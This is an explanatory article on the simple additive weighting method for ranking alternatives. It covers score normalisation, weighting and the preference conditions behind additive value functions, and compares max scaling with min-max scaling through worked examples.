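# Simple additive weighting: normalisation, weights and compensation between criteria

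## How a weighted sum of scores is built

Simple additive weighting, also called the weighted sum model, is a method for ranking alternatives on several criteria. Each alternative, such as a flat, a bid or a job candidate, has a score on every criterion, such as price or quality. The person doing the ranking puts the scores on a common scale, multiplies each by its criterion's weight and adds up the products. The alternative with the highest total ranks first. The method is the simplest in multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing among options that are better on some criteria and worse on others.

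A weighted sum is as easy to calculate as an average, but Morton (2017) remarks in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that using it well takes a good deal of conceptual care. Probabilities can be related to counts, because half of the events that a good forecaster puts at 50% will happen. It is less obvious how to arrive at the numbers in a weighted sum, which are based on preferences.

### The table of alternatives and criteria

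The method starts with a table that has a row for each alternative and a column for each criterion, though some authors swap the two. Each entry is a raw score, which is the alternative's measured performance in units that suit the criterion. The alternatives have to be the same sort of thing. Morton's example of a pair that doesn't meet this requirement is a facility that will deliver benefits for five years and another that will deliver them for a hundred.

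*Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives* (MacCrimmon, 1968), from the American research institute RAND, gives an early worked table comparing three imaginary weapon systems, X, Y and Z, on six criteria. Range was in nautical miles, delivery time in hours and explosive yield in megatons, while accuracy, vulnerability and payload flexibility had only verbal grades such as "high" or "average". MacCrimmon converted these grades to numbers, with 9 points for "very high", 7 for "high", 5 for "average", 3 for "low" and 1 for "very low", and called the assignment highly arbitrary.

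A longer range is better but a longer delivery time is worse, so the scores have to be converted until a higher number is better on every criterion. For vulnerability, MacCrimmon reversed the scale, so that "very low" scored 9. For delivery time, MacCrimmon divided 5 by the number of hours, which gives 1 point to a system that takes five hours, 5 points to one that takes an hour and 10 points to one that takes half an hour. This conversion already involves a kind of judgement, because cutting the time from five hours to one adds four points, while cutting it by a further half hour adds five.

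Cost is the most familiar criterion to be minimised, but practitioners disagree about whether it belongs in the table. The psychologist Ward Edwards ordinarily treats it as one more criterion, which enters the sum with a minus sign. In *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, Edwards (1976) makes an exception for a fixed budget, where the buyer should fund projects in order of benefit per unit of cost until the money runs out. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) instead keeps cost out of the weighted sum, so that analysts can estimate it by the usual rules and then compare it with the total benefit.

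### Normalise, weight, add, rank

With the table complete, four steps remain.

1. Normalise: convert the raw scores in each column to a common, unit-free scale on which higher is better.
2. Weight: multiply every normalised score by the weight of its criterion.
3. Add: sum the products along each row.
4. Rank: put the alternatives in descending order of their totals.

For m alternatives and n criteria, the formula is

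Sᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + wₙxᵢₙ

Here Sᵢ is the total of alternative i, where i runs from 1 to m. Its normalised score is xᵢ₁ on criterion 1, xᵢ₂ on criterion 2, and so on up to xᵢₙ on criterion n. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the same for every alternative. By convention, they are non-negative and sum to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the scores. If all the scores lie between 0 and 10, so does the total.

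A table by Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, shows why scores are normalised before they are weighted. Its four alternatives have raw scores of 0.51 to 0.93 on the first criterion, 400 to 700 on the second and 2.98 to 8.25 on the third, where lower is better. The weights are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42. Combining the weighted raw scores, with the third subtracted, would rank the alternatives by the second criterion alone, because a difference of 100 there outweighs any difference on the other two. Wang and Rangaiah first rescale each criterion so that the best score is 1. For the first two criteria they divide each score by the highest, and for the third they divide the lowest score by each score. The weighted totals are then 0.685, 0.665, 0.839 and 0.829, and the alternative that scored 700 on the second criterion comes last instead of first.

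Dividing by the best figure is one of several ways to normalise. Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah (2024), in *Selected Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods and Their Applications to Product and System Design*, list four, and allow users to skip the step when the columns are already comparable. Analysts also choose how to set the weights. Some ask the people responsible for the decision, and others compute weights from the spread of the figures in the table. In 1965, *Weighting Multiple Criteria* compared six methods of collecting such judgements from experts. Both choices matter, and Tofallis, in *Add or multiply?*, a tutorial on scoring, describes normalisation as only "apparently innocuous".

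### Three flats

The rest of the procedure is easiest to see when the scores need no conversion. Suppose someone looking for a home has rated three flats for size and quiet, each from 0 to 10 with 10 the best, and gives size a weight of 0.6 and quiet a weight of 0.4.

| Flat | Size | Quiet | Weighted sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 | 4.8 + 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Q | 5 | 9 | 3.0 + 3.6 | 6.6 |
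| R | 4 | 2 | 2.4 + 0.8 | 3.2 |

Q wins, even though size has the larger weight and P is the much larger flat. P's three-point lead in size is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and Q's six-point lead in quiet is worth 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, so Q's total is 0.6 higher.

Only the differences between totals are meaningful. The Government Analysis Function warns readers not to conclude from a chart of totals that one option has twice the benefit of another, because the zero on such a scale is a chosen starting point. Although Q's total is a little over twice R's, this does not mean that Q is twice as good a flat.

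### Dominance and efficient alternatives

One alternative dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. P and Q both dominate R. P is larger and quieter than R, so nobody who cares only about size and quiet would choose R while P is available. P has a higher total than R for any positive weights, because the difference is four times the weight of size plus the weight of quiet.

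An alternative is efficient if no other alternative dominates it. Economists call such an alternative "Pareto-optimal", after Vilfredo Pareto, and statisticians call it "admissible". P and Q are both efficient, since P is larger and Q is quieter. As MacCrimmon points out, checking for dominance requires very little of the person deciding. They only need to know which score is better within each column, not how much better it is or how the columns compare. Because the check uses so little information, it seldom settles a choice. All three weapon systems in MacCrimmon's table are efficient. If Y had needed five hours for delivery, as X did, X would have dominated Y, but the choice between X and Z would still have been open.

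Deleting dominated alternatives at the start is safe when making a single choice from a complete table, but not when ranking the alternatives. For example, Q dominates a fourth flat rated 5 for size and 8 for quiet, because Q is as large and one point quieter. Yet the fourth flat's total is 6.2, which puts it ahead of the efficient P. A tenant who wanted the best two flats would lose the second by deleting it early.

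The other danger is that the table may leave out a criterion. In the Government Analysis Function's running example, a fictional crisis response and training centre, four of the other options dominate option A. The guide advises against dropping A at that stage because cost is not among the criteria and A may turn out to be cheap. Likewise, R, the small and noisy flat, could easily have the lowest rent.

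### Why equal totals lie on a straight line

The flats can be plotted on a chart, with size on the horizontal axis and quiet on the vertical axis. P is at (8, 3) and has a total of 6.0. Losing one point of size lowers the total by 0.6, and each point of quiet adds 0.4, so 1.5 extra points of quiet make up for each point of size lost. Flats at (7, 4.5), (6, 6) and (5, 7.5) therefore all tie with P.

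The compensating amount never changes, because the weights don't depend on how large or quiet the flat already is. Equal steps to the left go with equal steps upward, so the points form a straight line. Its slope is the exchange rate between the criteria, the amount of one that makes up for losing one unit of the other. Here it is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5 points of quiet for each point of size.

The same reasoning holds for any other total, so the lines for 5, 6 and 7 are parallel, with higher totals further up and to the right. The flats can be ranked by the lines they lie on. At size 5, P's line passes through 7.5 on the quiet axis. Q is at 9, which is 1.5 points above the line, and multiplying this by the quiet weight of 0.4 gives Q's lead of 0.6. With three criteria the lines become planes, and with more than three the totals can't be drawn this way, but the same algebra applies.

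Economists draw similar charts for consumers, with curves that join the bundles of goods a person likes equally well. MacCrimmon notes that only straight lines give a single rate of exchange, and calls this a very special case, though perhaps a fair approximation over part of the range. The lines for a weighted sum are straight when the chart plots scores, but they would bend on a chart drawn in square metres if a curved function turned square metres into points for size.

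### Where the method came from

Weighted sums have no single inventor, and later authors credit the method to works that made rather different contributions. Churchman and Ackoff (1954), in *An Approximate Measure of Value*, wrote for operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should run their activities. They held that the best course of action is the one with the greatest "expected total weighted efficiency". Efficiency is how well an action serves a given outcome, and the weight is the importance of that outcome. Their own contribution was a way to estimate the weights from choices that decision-makers had made or said they would make. *Utility Measurement in Public Health Decision Making* describes how a large public health agency later applied the technique to its objectives, and how the resulting weights went into a model for allocating a federal grant.

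In *Additive Utilities with Incomplete Product Sets*, Fishburn (1967) proved a theorem about when a sum can represent a person's preferences, stating the condition as an axiom about those preferences. The theorem holds for finite sets even when some combinations of levels do not exist. For example, if a town has no flat that is both huge and silent, a sum can still represent preferences over the flats it does have.

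Wang and Rangaiah refer readers to MacCrimmon's memorandum for the method. The memorandum was a survey, and additive weighting was already common when it appeared. MacCrimmon cited its use in choosing jobs, business investments, computers, products, military hardware and disarmament strategies. In the weapons example, the weights ran from 0.10 for range to 0.25 for accuracy, and the totals were 6.5 for X, 4.6 for Y and 6.7 for Z. MacCrimmon also complained that users seldom checked the conditions under which such a sum makes sense.

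Edwards turned the weighted sum into a routine for busy officials, called the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique (SMART). The technique dates from 1971, and the best-known account of it, published in 1977, began as a conference talk in 1975. Participants give the least important criterion a rating of 10 and rate the others in proportion, so a criterion twice as important gets 20. Dividing each rating by the sum of all the ratings gives the weights. For example, someone choosing a flat who rated quiet at 10 and size at 15 would get weights of 0.4 and 0.6. An expert then scores each alternative from 0 to 100 on each criterion, or a straight line converts a measured quantity to that scale. The weighted average of these scores is the alternative's overall score. Edwards thought eight criteria were plenty and fifteen too many, because the minor ones end up with almost no weight.

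More elaborate methods asked people when they would be indifferent between imaginary options. In Edwards's experience, the answers were unreliable, and the questions bored people into rejecting the exercise or giving whatever answers the sequence of questions suggested. Edwards illustrated the simpler rating methods with coastal planning in California, indices of water quality, and the research programme of a federal child development office, which was the only example that involved real decisions.

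### Where people use it now

Engineers use weighted sums to pick one design from a set of efficient ones that an optimisation program has produced. Wang and Rangaiah also list project selection and resource allocation as uses. Public buyers score tenders this way, and they commonly set the criteria and weights before they receive any bids. The University of Leeds scores proposals to change how it works in the same way, using a *prioritisation matrix* with criteria such as operating budget and sustainability.

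The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, has a supplement, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, which lets central government departments use weighted totals to narrow down a long list of options. They must assess the short list with cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. The supplement forbids "simple scoring and weighting", although its own worked example multiplies scores by weights and adds the results. The ban is aimed at weights that people assign to a criterion for its general importance, without asking how far the options differ on it and how much that difference matters.

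## What preferences an additive score assumes

A weighted sum ranks any set of alternatives, but the ranking may not match the decision maker's preferences. Some preferences fit a sum only after a nonlinear function converts the scores, and others fit no sum at all. In the early 1960s, economists and psychologists worked out which preferences a sum can represent. This theory is called conjoint measurement, and Bouyssou and Pirlot introduce it in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*.

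A value function gives each alternative a number, and a preferred alternative gets a higher one. In an additive value function, the number is a sum with one term for each criterion:

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the raw score of alternative x on criterion 1, and v₁ is the single-criterion value function that converts this score into value. The functions may be curved. Simple additive weighting is the special case in which each term is a weight times a straight-line function of the raw score.

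A value function, additive or not, can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two alternatives, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if a person who finds P at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, also finds P at least as good as R.

### Preferential independence

A diner who prefers red wine with steak and white wine with fish can't have an additive value function over main courses and wines. For steak, v(steak) + v(red) would have to be larger than v(steak) + v(white), so v(red) > v(white). The same reasoning about fish gives v(white) > v(red).

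These preferences violate preferential independence. A group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences between alternatives with the same levels on the other criteria don't depend on what those levels are. The criteria are mutually preferentially independent if this holds for every group. An additive score requires mutual preferential independence because a level shared by two alternatives adds the same amount to both totals, so it can't affect which is larger.

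With three or more criteria, it is not enough to check them one at a time. The lecture slides by Bouyssou, *Decisions with multiple attributes*, compare four jobs:

| Criterion | Job a | Job b | Job c | Job d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nights at home | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Attractiveness of city | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Salary increase | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Someone may want more of each criterion whatever the levels of the other two, so that each criterion passes the test by itself. Bouyssou thinks the same person could reasonably prefer a to b, because the attractive city makes up for the nights away, but prefer d to c, because with the raise it no longer does. No sum can reproduce both choices, because the salary term cancels from each comparison. Checking for dominance would still be safe for this person, since it only requires each criterion to pass the test by itself.

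### The representation theorem

With three or more criteria, mutual preferential independence is nearly sufficient for an additive value function. When at least three criteria matter to a person and every criterion has finely graded levels, the person's preferences have an additive value function if and only if they are complete, transitive and mutually preferentially independent, and also meet a technical requirement called the Archimedean condition.

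The economist Gérard Debreu proved a version of the theorem for continuous preferences in 1960. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved an algebraic version for two criteria in 1964, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky extended in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Decision analysts mostly know the result from Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

In the technical conditions, a criterion is "essential" if at least one change in its level matters to the person. "Restricted solvability" means that the levels have no gaps. If a flat would be better than flat P with 80 square metres and worse than P with 40, some size in between must make the two equally good. The condition applies only when one level is too good and another not good enough, so it doesn't imply that every drawback can be offset. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a firm may refuse to enter the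 cocaine market at any level of profit. The Archimedean condition rules out infinitely large differences in value, so enough equal small improvements will exceed any given level.

Two criteria need an extra condition, because mutual preferential independence then amounts to checking them one at a time. The extra condition is a rule about ties, called the Thomsen condition. Suppose a tenant likes a noisy flat of 75 square metres exactly as much as a silent one of 40, and a noisy flat of 55 exactly as much as one of 40 with average noise. If a sum represents these preferences, then

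v(75) + v(noisy) = v(40) + v(silent)

v(40) + v(average) = v(55) + v(noisy)

Adding the two equations and cancelling v(40) and v(noisy) leaves v(75) + v(average) = v(55) + v(silent). The tenant must therefore be indifferent between 75 square metres with average noise and 55 square metres with no noise. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) explain in *Multiattribute Utility Theory* that with three or more criteria, independence and solvability together make the Thomsen condition unnecessary.

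A real table has a limited number of alternatives and perhaps no exact ties, so there may be nothing to test the Thomsen condition on. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an order of nine alternatives, built from three levels on each of two criteria, that passes every independence test but that no additive score can reproduce. Adding two of its comparisons implies that one total is larger than another, while adding two others implies that it is smaller. Ruling out all such contradictions takes an infinite series of conditions, each covering longer chains of comparisons. Any particular table needs only a finite number of them, and a computer can check these together by testing whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

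### Why one scale can't be stretched alone

The proof of the theorem builds the functions step by step, much as one measures a long rod by laying copies of a short one end to end. The starting point is a noisy flat of 40 square metres, and the step from 40 to 50 square metres counts as one unit of value. If a quieter flat of 40 square metres is exactly as good as a noisy one of 50, that improvement in quiet is also worth one unit. A further improvement is worth a second unit if it makes a flat of 40 square metres as good as one of 50 that has only the first improvement. The steps in quiet can then be used to measure size in the same way.

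Two choices in this procedure are arbitrary. Moving the starting point adds a constant to each function, and the constants may differ between criteria. Changing the unit multiplies all the functions by the same positive number. When the levels are finely graded, no other changes are possible. If the functions vᵢ and uᵢ both represent the same preferences, then

uᵢ = αvᵢ + βᵢ

where each criterion has its own βᵢ but all of them share one α. Finite tables can leave more room. In a case with six alternatives, Bouyssou and Pirlot change one value from 1 to 2, leave the rest alone and get the same order.

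The flats from the previous section show what this means for weights. P scored 8 for size and 3 for quiet, Q scored 5 and 9, and with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 Q won by 6.6 to 6.0. Adding 5 points to every size score raises both totals by 3, so Q's lead is unchanged. But doubling only the size scores makes the totals 10.8 for P and 9.6 for Q, and P wins. To undo the change, the weight of size has to fall to 0.3. Dividing both weights by their new sum, 0.7, makes them add up to 1 again, at roughly 0.43 and 0.57. This doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies both terms of each total by the same number.

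A weight therefore has meaning only relative to the scale it multiplies. Stretching one criterion's scores while keeping the old weights changes how much of a gain on that criterion is needed to offset a loss on another.

### Straight lines and diminishing returns

The theorem allows the single-criterion functions to take any shape. Simple additive weighting makes them straight lines when it normalises raw scores by dividing by a constant, with or without first subtracting another constant. Each extra unit of a raw score then adds the same value, however high the score already is.

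Money is the standard case where this goes wrong, because an extra £10,000 usually matters more to someone on £20,000 than to someone on £80,000. Suppose that each doubling of salary is worth the same to a job seeker. On a scale from 0 at £20,000 to 1 at £80,000, a salary of £40,000 is then worth 0.5, since it is one doubling out of two. A straight line gives it only 0.33. If salary and free time each have a weight of 0.5, two jobs might compare as follows:

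| Job | Salary | Free time (0 to 1) | Total with straight line | Total with curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £80,000 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | £40,000 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The straight line gives A the higher score, although the job seeker prefers B. The error shrinks as the salary range narrows. If the salaries on offer ran only from £38,000 to £42,000, the same curve would put £40,000 at 0.51 and the line would put it at 0.50, a difference that would rarely affect a choice.

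Diminishing returns can also produce choices that no straight-line sum can represent. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jacket to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If value rose in proportion to the number of each item, the first choice would mean that a pair of trousers is worth more than a jacket, so six pairs would have to be preferred to three of each. Curved functions can represent both choices. If three pairs of trousers are worth 5, six pairs 6 and three jackets 4, the totals are 5 against 4 in the first choice and 9 against 6 in the second.

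### Strength of preference

The conditions so far concern only which alternative a person prefers, not by how much. Replacing each additive total V by its exponential turns the sum into a product but keeps the alternatives in the same order, so a person's choices can't show whether value adds or multiplies.

Many analysts also want the differences between values to be meaningful. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, borrow an example of a doctor who rates possible places to work. San Francisco gets 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If the ratings measure strength of preference, moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement for the doctor than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). A value function whose differences represent such comparisons is called "measurable".

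*Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) sets out the theory of these functions for several criteria. An additive function exists if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent and the person's judgements meet two further conditions. The first, difference consistency, ties strength of preference to preference itself. If the doctor prefers Boston to Chicago, the step up from Ann Arbor to Boston must be bigger than the step from Ann Arbor to Chicago. The second, difference independence, must hold for at least one criterion, and means that an improvement on that criterion is equally large whatever the levels of the others. In 1997, *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions* supplied a technical condition missing from Dyer and Sarin's theorem on when such functions are additive or multiplicative.

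Some economists distrust the idea of comparing strengths of preference. Mark Machina remarked that if someone asked him to make such a comparison, he would ask what the question meant. Choosing San Francisco over Boston shows which city the doctor prefers, but no choice corresponds to a judgement that one improvement is bigger than another.

### What separate scoring takes for granted

Smith and Dyer wrote their paper as an argument with each other. It began with a 134-criterion model that analysts had built for the US Air Force, in which project teams agreed on the shape of each criterion's function before fixing points on it. Smith thought mutual preferential independence was enough to justify adding the functions. Dyer replied that this condition guarantees suitable functions exist, but doesn't justify finding them one criterion at a time.

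Strictly, the midpoint of a criterion's scale is the level at which a person would give up as much of some other criterion to move from the worst level to the midpoint as to move from the midpoint to the best level. Most analysts leave out the other criterion and ask which level gives half the improvement. That question is about strength of preference, and the answer is reliable only if difference independence holds.

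Smith and Dyer illustrate the problem with a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years and a function of yearly consumption. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1, and the longest life is 50 years. The three criteria are mutually preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The person would naturally say that the quality level halfway between 0.2 and 1 is 0.6, but the correct midpoint for an additive function is about 0.447. This is because, starting from 50 years, the person would give up 40 of them to raise quality from 0.2 to 0.447, and the same 40 to raise it from 0.447 to 1.

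The shorter question leads to wrong rankings as well as wrong midpoints. With consumption fixed, this person is indifferent between 50 years at quality 0.2 and about 5.6 years at 0.6. If a sum treats 0.6 as the midpoint and its weights match this indifference, it also gives equal scores to 50 years at 0.6 and 5.6 years in perfect health. The person strongly prefers the 50 years, because quality times the square root of length is about 4.2 for the long life and 2.4 for the short one.

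Smith then suggested avoiding strength of preference by putting a price on everything. If the doctor is indifferent between earning $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor for the same job, living in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 more to the doctor than living in Ann Arbor. Dyer pointed out that adding up such prices again assumes difference independence, because the price must not depend on the salary. It also assumes that value rises linearly with money. If each extra dollar of salary adds less value than the one before, the doctor would pay more to live in San Francisco when earning more.

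The argument doesn't show that separate scoring is wrong in general. Dyer finds that people are quite willing to compare improvements, and the full procedure is so demanding that the two authors know of only one application. But mutual preferential independence alone can't justify the 0-to-100 ratings that Edwards asked experts to give on each criterion. The analyst also has to check whether an improvement on one criterion is worth more when another is high.

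### Checking the premises with a decision maker

To test whether preferences are transitive, an analyst can ask for pairwise comparisons and look for cycles, such as P over Q, Q over R and R over P. Indifference can also fail to be transitive, which is harder to notice. A tenant who can't tell 60 square metres from 61, or 61 from 62, may still notice the difference between 60 and 70. Redefining the criteria won't fix this, but the analyst can treat very close totals as ties. Completeness fails when someone can't compare two alternatives at all. Abdellaoui and Gonzales mention duck and apple pie, a main course and a dessert. The remedy in this case is to compare whole meals.

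To test preferential independence, the analyst picks two alternatives that differ on some criteria and have the same levels on the rest, asks which is better, then changes the shared levels and asks again. If the preference switches, as it did with the jobs, the condition has failed. With six criteria, there are 62 groups of criteria to test, but Bouyssou and Pirlot note that not all of them need testing when the levels are finely graded.

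Redefining the criteria often repairs this kind of failure. Bouyssou extends the meal with a dessert, for a diner who wants sherbet after steak and cake after fish, and who cares most about matching the wine to the dish. Scoring each dish and wine as a pair isn't enough, because the choice of dessert also depends on the dish. A sum does work with one score for the dish and wine and another for the dish and dessert:

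- Steak with red scores 6, fish with white 4, steak with white 2 and fish with red 0.
- Sherbet after steak and cake after fish score 1, and the other two combinations score 0.

Many authors hold that failures of independence nearly always come from badly chosen criteria. Bouyssou suspects that Ralph Keeney would say the table lacked a criterion for the richness of the meal. The meal example supports this view, but scoring combinations can be laborious, since ten dishes and ten wines make a hundred pairs. Rules such as the Choquet integral instead keep the original criteria and model the interaction between them.

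With two criteria, the analyst can also test the Thomsen condition by finding two ties and asking whether the third tie, which the condition predicts, also holds. The answers involve imaginary flats and exact indifference, so a slight mismatch is only weak evidence against an additive score. A more practical test is to collect ordinary preferences and use a linear program to search for functions that fit them. If there are none, the program can find a small set of judgements for the person to reconsider.

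Restricted solvability is doubtful for a criterion such as the number of rooms, because no flat has two and a half rooms. Replacing rooms with floor area may solve the problem if the tenant's concern is space. The Archimedean condition fails for someone who would refuse even the slightest loss of safety for any gain in comfort. If the person means only that some level of safety is essential, a minimum requirement can replace the absolute priority.

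To test whether value rises linearly with salary, the analyst can ask a person how many days of holiday an extra £5,000 is worth at a salary of £25,000, and again at £75,000, with the same holiday allowance in both cases. If the answers differ, the relationship is curved. The analyst can then replace salary with its logarithm, or with a curve drawn from the person's answers, and still add the scores.

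Difference consistency rarely needs a separate test. As Beinat (1997) explains in *Multiattribute value function theory*, it also requires that if two options are equally good, the strength of preference between each of them and any third option is the same. Someone whose ratings break this rule has probably misunderstood the question, and the analyst should ask it again.

Difference independence deserves more attention, because the health example fails it despite satisfying preferential independence. The analyst should ask whether the same improvement in health is worth more in a long life than in a short one. If so, combining quality and length of life into one criterion removes the interaction between them. In Smith and Dyer's example this would only partly solve the problem, because the combined criterion would still multiply the value of consumption.

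## Dividing by the maximum and min-max scaling compared

Even when value rises linearly with every raw score, the analyst has to choose a common scale for the criteria. Max scaling divides each raw score by the largest one on the same criterion. Min-max scaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, and places the others proportionally in between. Both methods keep the alternatives in the same order on each criterion, but they can produce different overall rankings with the same weights.

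### The formulas

If higher raw scores are better, a raw score x becomes

x ÷ max (max scaling)

(x − min) ÷ (max − min) (min-max scaling)

where max and min are the highest and lowest raw scores on the criterion. The difference between them is the range. On a test with scores from 590 to 700, a score of 650 becomes 650 ÷ 700, or about 0.93, with max scaling and 60 ÷ 110, or about 0.55, with min-max scaling.

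If lower raw scores are better, as with prices, the min-max formula becomes (max − x) ÷ (max − min). Max scaling has three versions for this case:

- min ÷ x
- 1 − x ÷ max
- (max + min − x) ÷ max

The last two differ only by a constant, min ÷ max, so they always give the same ranking. The first is a curve and can give a different ranking. *Comparative Analysis of Normalization Techniques in the Context of MCDM Problems* (Aytekin, 2021) lists the first two among more than twenty techniques.

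### How the scaling sets the exchange rate

Under max scaling, one extra raw unit raises the normalised score by 1 ÷ max, so it raises the total by w ÷ max, where w is the criterion's weight. Under min-max scaling, the same unit raises the total by w ÷ range. The exchange rate between two criteria is the ratio of these effects. One unit of criterion 1 is therefore worth

(w₁ ÷ d₁) ÷ (w₂ ÷ d₂)

units of criterion 2, where d₁ and d₂ are the two maxima under max scaling and the two ranges under min-max scaling. Changing the scaling usually changes this exchange rate, even if nobody touches the weights.

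Carrino (2016), in *Data Versus Survey-based Normalisation in a Multidimensional Analysis of Social Inclusion*, shows that a one-unit change in an indicator affects the index by the indicator's weight times the slope of its scaling function. The paper's index covers 63 regions in five European countries and gives equal weights to life expectancy, early school leaving, long-term unemployment and poverty. Life expectancy ranged from 77.5 to 84.2 years, and long-term unemployment from 0.3% to 18.2%. With min-max scaling between these extremes, a year of life expectancy is worth about 2.7 percentage points of long-term unemployment (17.9 ÷ 6.7). With the same weights, straight-line max scaling would make it worth about 0.2 points (18.2 ÷ 84.2), or about a twelfth as much.

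### Six candidates, two rankings

Tofallis takes an example from a 1995 book by Yoon and Hwang. Six candidates have scores on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a grade point average (GPA) and three ratings. The last two columns give each candidate's total and rank under the two scalings.

| Candidate | GRE | GPA | College | Recommendation | Interview | Max scaling | Min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
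| A | 690 | 3.1 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0.796 (5th) | 0.548 (3rd) |
| B | 590 | 3.9 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 0.828 (3rd) | 0.433 (6th) |
| C | 600 | 3.6 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.822 (4th) | 0.436 (5th) |
| D | 620 | 3.8 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0.836 (2nd) | 0.498 (4th) |
| E | 700 | 2.8 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.790 (6th) | 0.550 (2nd) |
| F | 650 | 4.0 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0.854 (1st) | 0.589 (1st) |
| Weight | 30% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 15% | | |

F wins either way, but E rises from last place to second, and B falls from third to last. A comparison of E with D shows where the change comes from:

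| Difference between E and D | Effect with max scaling | Effect with min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| E is 80 points higher on the GRE | +0.03 | +0.22 |
| E is 3 points higher for college | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| E is 1.0 lower on GPA | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| E is 6 points lower for recommendation | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| E's total minus D's | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The test has the largest weight, but everyone did fairly well on it. The lowest score, B's 590, is 84% of the maximum, so max scaling puts all the test scores between 0.84 and 1. The gap between the best and worst test scores then adds less than 0.05 to a total. Recommendations have half the weight, but their scaled scores run from 0.4 to 1, so the gap between best and worst adds 0.09. Min-max scaling makes both criteria run from 0 to 1, so the largest difference on each equals its weight, 0.30 for the test and 0.15 for recommendations.

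The exchange rates differ accordingly. One interview point is worth 35 GRE points under max scaling and about 9 under min-max scaling.

### Converting one set of weights into the other

A criterion's contribution to a min-max total can be rewritten in terms of the max-scaled score:

w × (x − min) ÷ range = (w × max ÷ range) × (x ÷ max) − (w × min ÷ range)

The last term is the same for every alternative, so it can't affect the ranking. Min-max scaling with weights w therefore ranks alternatives exactly as max scaling does with new weights proportional to

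w × max ÷ range

For the six candidates, the conversion works out as follows:

| Criterion | Stated weight | Max ÷ range | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 30 | 700 ÷ 110 = 6.36 | 190.9 | 53% |
| GPA | 20 | 4.0 ÷ 1.2 = 3.33 | 66.7 | 19% |
| College | 20 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.50 | 50.0 | 14% |
| Recommendation | 15 | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 | 25.0 | 7% |
| Interview | 15 | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 | 25.0 | 7% |

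An analyst who prefers max scaling can thus reproduce the min-max ranking by giving the test a weight of 53% instead of 30%. Converting the other way multiplies each weight by range ÷ max. Max scaling with the stated weights gives the same ranking as min-max scaling with weights of about 13% for the test, 16% for GPA, 22% for college, and 25% each for recommendation and interview.

The two scalings give the same ranking whenever max ÷ range is the same for every criterion, which happens when the lowest score is the same fraction of the highest for each one, such as always half or always zero. They differ most when the scores on some criteria start near zero and those on others are bunched far above it.

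The algebra also shows that subtracting the minimum doesn't change the ranking. Mukhametzyanov, in *Basic Principles and Techniques of Normalization of Multidimensional Data*, proves that such shifts have no effect on weighted-sum rankings in general, so only the divisors matter. The same paper nevertheless advises against scalings that leave one criterion's scores higher on the 0-to-1 scale than another's, because the higher scores would have a "hidden priority". By the paper's own proof, such a difference in position can't change a weighted-sum ranking, though a difference in spread can.

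Tofallis finds it unsatisfactory that an arbitrary choice of scaling can change the outcome, but the choice is arbitrary only if the weights are unrelated to the scaling. Each of the two rankings is correct for the exchange rates behind it, and the committee would choose between them by judging which rates are right.

### Zero points, ratios and narrow ranges

Changing the unit of measurement affects neither scaling if the zero point stays the same. Converting metres to feet, for example, multiplies x, max and min by the same number, which then cancels. Changing the zero point affects max scaling but not min-max scaling. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so max scaling gives the cooler place 0.50 in Celsius and 0.74 in Fahrenheit. Min-max scaling gives the same results in both, because the conversion multiplies all temperature differences by the same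 number.

Many rankings include ratings with an arbitrary zero. Suppose a test and an interview have equal weights, and interviewers rate candidates from 1 to 5. One candidate scores 100 on the test and 4 in the interview, while another scores 78 and 5. With max scaling, the first candidate wins by 0.90 to 0.89. If the interviewers number the same five grades from 0 to 4, the interview scores become 3 and 4, and the second candidate wins by 0.89 to 0.875. Min-max scaling gives each candidate the same total under both numberings. Pavličić (2001), in *Normalisation Affects The Results of MADM Methods*, found that the type of rating scale can affect the final choice under what the paper calls simple and vector normalisation.

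Negative numbers cause more trouble for max scaling. If two firms lose 2 million and 10 million, the maximum is −2, so the firm with the smaller loss gets a score of 1 and the firm with the larger loss gets a score of 5. Min-max scaling still works with negative numbers, but it fails when all the scores on a criterion are equal, because it then divides by a range of zero. The analyst can drop such a criterion, since it can't affect the ranking.

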